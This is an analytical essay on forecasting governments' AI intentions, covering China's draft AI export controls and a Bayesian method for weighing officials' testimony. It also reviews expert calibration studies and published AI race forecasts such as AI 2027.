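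On October 16 China's commerce and science ministries published a draft that would put 23 AI technologies under export control. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the controls would cover models deployed abroad if they contain restricted technology. Foreigners could still use Chinese models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Technology already public through open-source releases would be exempt, and exporters of open-source technology would get simplified licensing.

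The outright bans are narrower than the total of 23 suggests. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists core technology from large models trained on the nation's sensitive data and from AI agents that serve national defense, critical infrastructure or core government work. Global Times is a party-run newspaper with reason to stress how limited the rules were, but Reuters' account is broadly compatible with its list.

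Exporters had to start registering certain transfers under the new system on the day the draft came out. Within a week, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and completed the process for open releases and licensing abroad, according to 第一财经's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026). Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quotes an assurance that companies can continue their commercial plans as usual. Both reports rely on the same social media account, which is linked to the state broadcaster, so they amount to one official message. 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记 合规路径落地提振中国AI“出海”信心* (2026) adds its own reporting, including that MiniMax's registration covers certain models it has not yet released.

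Of Graylin's explanations, narrow limits fit these events best. Officials were planning export controls, as the press had reported, but, as the laboratories had said, officials have not so far forced the leading ones to close their models. Asking whether the government is pressing a laboratory to close its models is different from asking whether it is planning export controls on AI. Disagreement among officials remains possible, since the draft looks like a compromise. Ignorance can't explain what any leaders from Alibaba, ByteDance or Z.ai said, because their companies were at the meetings, but Graylin doesn't say which leaders he spoke to.

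In May a group of Chinese legal experts discussed rules for open-source AI, and an official journal of the Supreme People's Court published a summary that proved to be one of the best guides to the October draft. The experts proposed a simple filing for basic tools, security reviews for more advanced technology, and a bar on releasing the most sensitive models publicly or abroad. Reuters cited the summary in July as a hint of what might follow. The draft has a similar structure, with registration for most transfers, restrictions on some technologies and bans on a few.

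### What would settle the disagreements

Several Chinese companies want to build AGI. The state treats AI as a national priority and increasingly as an asset to protect, but there is little public evidence that its leaders think AGI is near or are organizing the country to reach it first. ChinaTalk warned in early 2025 that its conclusion could soon be out of date, and Chinese models have improved greatly since then.

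Specialists also disagree about how long Beijing will tolerate open models. In the conference report, Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance, calls openness a long-term commitment and sees little incentive for a blanket ban. She adds that Beijing's vision implies that a few months' lead in AI would not be decisive. Graylin thinks the consensus behind open models may be less durable than the laboratories believe. The October draft partly supports both views, because it contains no blanket ban but gives officials a way to stop particular releases.

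Some of the events that would get the most attention would do little to resolve the dispute over AGI.

| Possible event | If leaders are racing to AGI | If they mainly want useful applications |
|---|---|---|
| The government gathers scarce chips for one or two laboratories' training runs | Likely | Unlikely, since factories, hospitals and agencies would need them |
| An official plan defines its goal as AI that surpasses people, with a budget and a date | Fairly likely, unless leaders keep it secret | Unlikely |
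| Regulators let leading laboratories skip months of review | Fairly likely | Unlikely |
| Spending on AI rises sharply | Likely | Also likely |
| Beijing bars the release of its most capable models abroad | Likely | Fairly likely, because of the fear of cyberattacks |

Chip allocation is probably the best of these to watch, because it forces officials to choose. Huawei's Atlas 950, which links up to 8,192 of the company's AI chips into one system, was due in the last quarter of 2026. Triolo expects the first users to be Huawei itself, state-backed cloud companies, telecom operators and laboratories that need an all-Chinese system. If most of the machines went to one laboratory's training runs instead, the believers would have a much stronger case.

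The dispute over open models should be easier to settle. The ministries stopped taking comments on the draft on November 15 and had apparently not published final rules by the end of the month. One industry researcher told Global Times that the draft bans exports of "core" large models and restricts "important" ones, so its effect depends largely on how broadly officials interpret those words. The next strong Chinese model will be a good test, because its developer could publish it openly, release it only in China or offer it abroad only through an app.

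A researcher who meets laboratory leaders at the next conference could ask what they had to file before their last open release, how long approval took, and whether officials asked for changes. The researcher could partly check the answers against other laboratories' release dates.

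## How far should testimony move a forecast?

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for learning from evidence, to decide how much an official's statement about a government's AI plans should change an estimate. The first step is to convert the estimate to odds, so a 30% chance becomes 30 to 70, or about 0.43. The new odds equal the old odds times the likelihood ratio. That ratio is the probability of the official making the statement if the hypothesis is true, divided by the probability if it is false. A ratio above 1 raises the estimate and a ratio below 1 lowers it. If the official is equally likely to make the statement either way, the ratio is 1 and the estimate should not change.

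### One denial, one admission

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 30% chance that a certain military intends to field weapons that attack people without human approval. All the numbers here are invented. The forecaster asks an official in the defense ministry. If the military does intend it, the official will deny it 80% of the time, either to protect the plan or because they don't know about it. If the military doesn't intend it, the official will deny it 95% of the time. In the other 5% of cases, the official misunderstands the question, boasts, or mistakes one office's ambition for policy.

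The likelihood ratio for a denial is 0.80 / 0.95, or 0.84. This lowers the odds from 0.43 to 0.36, and the probability from 30% to 27%. The ratio for an admission is 0.20 / 0.05, or 4, which raises the probability to 63%.

Counting cases gives the same answer. Among 1,000 such militaries, 300 would have the intention and 700 would not. The forecaster would hear 240 denials from the first group and 665 from the second, so 240 of the 905 denials, or 27%, would be false. Of the 95 admissions, 60 would be true.

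The forecaster should therefore expect a denial about nine times in ten, and a denial should change the forecast very little. The question is still worth asking because there is a one in ten chance of an admission, and because a good follow-up question might reveal the conditions under which the policy would change.

### Counting one briefing five times

Now suppose five officials deny the plan. Multiplying the odds by 0.84 five times would lower the estimate to about 15%. But if all five had attended the same briefing and repeated its talking points, the last four denials would have followed the first whether or not the plan existed. Their likelihood ratio is 1, and the estimate should stay at 27%.

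Most cases fall between full independence and pure repetition. In these cases, the forecaster can estimate how likely the second denial was, given the first. If the second official works in a different ministry, that probability might be 90% if the military has the plan and 97% if it doesn't. The forecast then falls from 27% to 25%.

Copying can be hard to spot. The officials who gave CNN and NOTUS the same line used nearly identical words, but a more careful press office would have varied the wording. AI tools add another way to count evidence twice. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* points out that forecasts by OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prediction-market prices it was shown. Averaging the model's forecasts with those prices would have been almost the same as counting the market twice.

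Evidence of a different kind helps much more. Suppose the forecaster finds a procurement notice for software that lets a drone find and attack people after it loses contact with its operator. The probability that the military would publish such a notice is 0.50 if it has the intention and 0.10 if it doesn't, for a likelihood ratio of 5. Without the intention, it might publish the notice because one laboratory was experimenting. Together with one denial, the notice raises the estimate to about 64%. A forecaster who had counted the briefing five times would reach only 48% with the same notice.

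This is why researchers use triangulation, which means checking a claim against different kinds of sources whose errors have different causes. Multiplying the two ratios assumes that the notice and the denial are independent given the truth. That is probably close to right if the purchasing office and the official never spoke, but it would be wrong if the official had read the notice and agreed to be interviewed to explain it away.

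### From intention to outcome

A forecast of what the military will have also depends on whether it delivers on time and whether units end up with such weapons by an unplanned route. With the earlier guesses of 50% for on-time delivery and 10% for an unplanned route, the chance that the weapons are in service by the end of 2030 is 0.64 × 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.1, or about 36%.

The same calculation gave 22% before any evidence came in. The denial alone would have lowered it to 21%, and the admission would have raised it only to 35%.

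The next table changes one guess at a time, starting from the case with one denial and one notice.

| Changed guess | Chance of intention | Chance of weapons in service by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 36% |
| The starting estimate is 10% | 32% | 23% |
| The starting estimate is 50% | 81% | 42% |
| A denial is equally likely either way | 68% | 37% |
| The notice is 25% likely without the intention | 42% | 27% |
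| Delivery on time is 20% likely | 64% | 16% |
| Delivery on time is 80% likely | 64% | 55% |
| An unplanned route is 30% likely | 64% | 43% |

The chance of delivery on time affects this forecast most. It is also one of the easier guesses to improve, because militaries leave records of missed targets, such as Replicator's. How often officials lie hardly affects the forecast, so another week spent estimating it would add little.

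### Sorting what officials say

Four things about a statement largely determine its likelihood ratio, and a researcher can note all of them on the day of the interview.

How far testimony should move a forecast depends partly on what the speaker was in a position to know. An outsider's sincere denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, meaning the outsider would be about as likely to make it whether it was true or false. The speaker's interests also matter, because an official who gains from a claim would probably make it even if it were false.

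Specific testimony is stronger evidence than vague testimony when somebody could catch a mistake in it. An official who says "no unit will receive that software before 2029" could be proved wrong, unlike one who says "we take human control seriously." Details that nobody can check, like those in Curveball's story, add very little.

How far testimony should move a forecast also depends on what the speaker would lose by being wrong. A minister who misleads a legislature may lose office, while an anonymous source loses nothing unless the researcher follows up.

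The table applies these points to five statements. The probabilities are again invented, and each estimate starts from 30%.

| Statement | Probability if the plan exists | Probability if it doesn't | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A spokesperson says policy requires "appropriate human judgment" | 0.99 | 0.99 | 30% |
| A diplomat with no link to the program denies the plan | 0.94 | 0.95 | 30% |
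| A defense ministry official denies it in an anonymous interview | 0.80 | 0.95 | 27% |
| A minister denies it in a report that legislators can investigate | 0.30 | 0.90 | 12.5% |
| A lawyer who reviewed the plan explains which approval step the weapon would skip | 0.10 | 0.01 | 81% |

The lawyer's statement is the strongest evidence, although nine out of ten lawyers would never make it. It is ten times as likely to come from someone describing a real plan as from someone who is mistaken or lying.

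### How well experts forecast politics

Officials and analysts also make forecasts about rivals or their own government, and researchers have tested how accurate such forecasts are. According to Harford's *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (2026), the psychologist Philip Tetlock was struck in the 1980s by fundamental disagreements among respected analysts about the Cold War. He then collected about 82,000 predictions from 284 experts and published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* in 2005. The average expert did little better than someone who gave every outcome the same chance, and worse than simple rules that extrapolated recent trends. Experts who explained everything with one big idea did worse than those who drew on many.

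*Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026) recounts that the US government then paid for a forecasting tournament, which began with a call for teams in 2010. One entrant was the Good Judgment Project, in which more than 2,000 volunteers made nearly a million forecasts about international politics. The project identified a small group of highly accurate "superforecasters". The volunteers as a whole were moderately overconfident. Events they rated 95% likely happened about 85% of the time.

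Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, surveyed 1,894 national security officials, both officers and civilians, from more than forty NATO allies and partners. Most were attending military colleges. The officials made 63,130 estimates of the chances that statements about world affairs were true. Of the statements they considered 90% likely, 57% were true.

Friedman scored the officials with the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between an estimate and the truth, counted as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it isn't. Lower is better, and someone who answers 50% every time gets 0.250. The officials averaged 0.280, and 68% of them would have done better by answering 50% every time. The statements they rated more likely were true more often, so they did know something, but their overconfidence canceled out what they knew.

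The officials Friedman surveyed also leaned toward saying yes. He asked half of one group for the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more. Across 280 questions like this, the average answers to the two versions added up to 110% rather than 100%. An interviewer who asks only "Will your rival field autonomous weapons?" should therefore expect estimates that are too high. It's safer to ask the official to divide 100% among several outcomes.

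Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from real reports by Canadian intelligence analysts and found the opposite mistake, underconfidence. In one example, which Policy Options printed with sensitive details removed, analysts judged two countries "very unlikely" to decide on an offensive war within six months, and the researchers coded this as a 1 in 10 chance. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, studied a larger set of 3,622 forecasts and could convert 2,013 of them from words to numbers. Those forecasts were very well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as the analysts said they would, but they were still somewhat underconfident.

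The analysts wrote reports over days or weeks, with editors, on subjects they covered full time. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 survey questions on many subjects in one sitting. These conditions may explain much of the difference, and an interview is more like the survey. A colonel who says there is a 90% chance that a rival will deploy such weapons is probably giving a first impression, and Friedman would advise treating it as closer to 60%. That correction shouldn't apply to an official describing a plan they helped write. The main risks there are that the official has a motive to mislead or doesn't know about work in other compartments.

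Overconfidence can be partly corrected. Friedman gave some of the officials a two-minute explanation of how overconfident earlier groups had been, and they did slightly better than the others, with an average score of 0.274 compared with 0.291. An interviewer could give the same explanation before asking for probabilities, although nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Institutions can also improve. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's work on 199 judgments about nuclear proliferation in American intelligence estimates, which were quite overconfident at first and got better over time.

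Expertise in the subject may not help with forecasts about AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute gathered 169 superforecasters and specialists to predict risks from AI, pandemics and war. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups were about equally accurate on the 38 questions that had an answer by mid-2025. Those were short-term questions, and specialists might do better on longer-term ones.

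AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish several systems from superforecasters. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human scores dated from 2024 and came from people working largely alone. But a newer contest with current human competitors gave a similar result. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), ten professionals beat the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, which was not a statistically significant difference. A little over a year earlier, the gap was about 20 points.

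A forecaster can get a decent starting estimate from an AI system in minutes. It is less clear whether the system can also judge how much an official's denial should change that estimate. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional questions, such as how one event would change the chances of another, among the things researchers still have to test. Questions about intentions are often conditional, and some never get an answer clear enough to score forecasts against.

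### Keeping score of sources

Mandel and Irwin (2021) note in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organizations don't track the accuracy of their forecasts, so they don't know their analysts' biases. A researcher who interviews officials can avoid this problem by turning what each one says into a claim with a date and a test.

An official on the planning team for the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command might tell a researcher that it will "definitely" be ready on schedule. The researcher should record that wording, the date, the official's job and how the official knows. The researcher should also record how the prediction will be judged, such as whether the command has a commander and has begun operations by October 1, 2027, and their own estimate before and after the interview. If the official attached a condition, such as Congress approving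 the funding, the researcher should record that too, because the prediction can be scored only if the condition is met.

Judging one source's reliability takes many predictions. Suppose a well-informed source is right 80% of the time and an ignorant one 50% of the time, and the researcher initially considers both types equally likely. If the source gets three out of four predictions right, the chance that they are well informed rises only to 62%. Sixteen out of twenty would raise it to 98%, but few officials will make twenty checkable predictions for one researcher. Researchers will learn faster by pooling their records and scoring types of source, such as program managers on delivery dates or retired generals on doctrine.

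Predictions that are easy to get right should count for less. An official who always says that nothing will change will usually be right, but will be wrong in the cases a forecaster cares about most. Repeated warnings, such as Pakistan's about India, have the reverse problem because they are usually wrong but can be right when it matters most.

### Forecasts that depend on what governments want

Several well-known AI forecasts depend on assumptions about state intentions. Their authors justified those assumptions in quite different ways.

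Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superhuman within a few years. In mid-2026 China's leader, who had been suspicious of software companies, commits fully to AI and starts to nationalize AI research. Almost half of the country's AI computing power goes to one group of laboratories, and China plans a huge data center at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. In February 2027 Chinese spies steal the leading American model. They said that "much of this is guesswork," supported by background research, expert interviews and extrapolated trends.

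In his Astral Codex Ten summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander writes that China wakes up at around the same time as the American government, in early 2027. That is at least six months later than in the story, so the date was probably never meant to be precise.

*Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), by a critic at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superhuman AI, agrees with most of the scenario's timeline. It expects less "waking up" by governments than the scenario does, but fiercer competition and a more formidable China. On this view, the race doesn't need a decision by China's leader, much as military units can end up with autonomous weapons that nobody planned. If so, evidence that Beijing isn't organizing a race would be a poor guide to whether one will happen.

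The forecast deserves credit for being checkable. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* scored the forecast's first months and found that the measurable quantities were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. The claims about China weren't due until mid-2026. That date has now passed, and the public record shows export rules and state stakes in start-ups but no merger of the laboratories. A defender could reply that China's leaders respond to AI progress rather than to the calendar. At 65% of the pace, the 15 months from publication to mid-2026 would take 23, so the change would be due around March 2027. Someone should record that date now, because a prediction can't be scored if its due date moves whenever it fails.

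Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicted that the American government would start its own AGI project by 2027 or 2028. *How did Leopold do?* finds that investment in infrastructure has outpaced his predictions, while the government's response has lagged behind them. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* reports growing national-security involvement but no such project, and treats the prediction as unresolved until the deadline.

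Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues for tighter limits on chip sales to China. It describes the Chinese Communist Party as "highly motivated" to make China the leading AI power and cites state spending, Chinese writing on military strategy, and the PLA's purchases of commercial AI. These are reasonable sources, but the paper treats testimony less evenly. It quotes Chinese executives who say chip shortages are holding them back, and dismisses officials who call the controls futile, saying they are "likely angling to influence" American policy. The executives also have a motive, because they want American chips, and so does Anthropic, which competes with their companies.

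Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, criticized the paper in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, including Anthropic's claim that a regime can field a new military AI capability "in weeks, not years." Ding's research found that electricity took decades to transform armed forces, mostly through communications, transport and logistics. In the invented case, this dispute affects the forecast more than anything an official could say. A 64% chance of intention becomes a 65% forecast if delivery by 2030 is almost certain, say 95%, but a 7% forecast if delivery would take decades and has only a 5% chance of happening by then.

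Ding allows that AI might spread faster than electricity, especially if it speeds up its own development. But when three OpenAI engineers built a product without writing any code by hand, they spent every Friday for a while cleaning up the AI's work, and an army would have far more to reorganize. A reader replied that Ding wasn't taking seriously how fast AI might improve. The speed of adoption may differ by system. A military can probably update the software on drones it already flies in weeks, but new command procedures take years.

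Other forecasts infer intentions from incentives. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that no superpower would let a rival turn a lead in AI into lasting dominance, so states would threaten to sabotage each other's most dangerous projects. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defended the idea against its critics, including a RAND researcher who wrote in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that the threat "just isn't credible." The researcher's objection is largely about capability, on the grounds that neither country could do enough damage without nuclear weapons. Interviews with leaders would therefore settle only part of this argument, because a president could sincerely intend to stop a rival's project and have no way of doing it.

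The case for an American race to AGI also depends on an assumption about intentions. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists four assumptions behind that case, one of which is that some other country is racing or probably will. A critic published in The Wire China thinks China doesn't appear to be racing, while Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, reads the Chinese government's directives as a plan to pursue applications and AGI together.

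Forecasts can also change what officials intend. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that even if China isn't racing now, it may feel compelled to start if the idea of a race takes hold. Chinese officials who honestly denied racing in 2026 could therefore still be poor guides to 2028. A forecaster can deal with this by making one estimate that assumes Washington races and another that assumes it doesn't. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a related complaint that many people who promote the race story stand to benefit from it. That is a reason to discount their testimony, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

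### Are invented numbers worse than none?

The obvious objection is that the forecaster made the numbers up. Nobody has watched 1,000 defense ministries and counted the denials, so a figure like 64% looks like a measurement but is calculated from guesses. Other people may also repeat it without its caveats. A forecaster who wants a particular answer can pick likelihoods that produce it, perhaps without noticing.

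Putting numbers on testimony can go wrong in these ways, but a forecaster who avoids numbers still has to guess how likely a denial was, and readers can't see that guess when it is expressed only in words. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff put the chance that a CIA-backed invasion of Cuba would succeed at about 30%, but told President Kennedy in writing that it had "a fair chance." Kennedy took that as encouragement, and the invasion at the Bay of Pigs failed. The general who wrote the phrase had expected people to read it as "not too good."

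Answering in words instead of percentages doesn't make people more careful either. When Friedman had some officials use phrases such as "likely", 32% of the statements they called "almost certain" were false. Words also convey less information. When researchers rounded 764,448 geopolitical forecasts to the few grades that such phrases allow, the forecasts became less accurate.

A forecaster can guard against wishful thinking by writing down the likelihoods before the interview and asking a colleague to do the same separately. If their estimates differ, they can argue about a specific question, such as how often an honest ministry would publish a notice like that one.

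A single denial is weak evidence under almost any sensible guess about how often an official with a secret plan would deny it. If the official would do so between 60% and 95% of the time, one denial leaves the estimate between 21% and 30%. The estimate after the procurement notice depends much more on the guess. If a military without the plan would publish the notice between 5% and 50% of the time, the estimate could be anywhere from 78% down to 27%. Here a forecaster should publish the whole range and explain that it depends on whether ordinary drones need the same software, which an engineer could probably answer better than an official.
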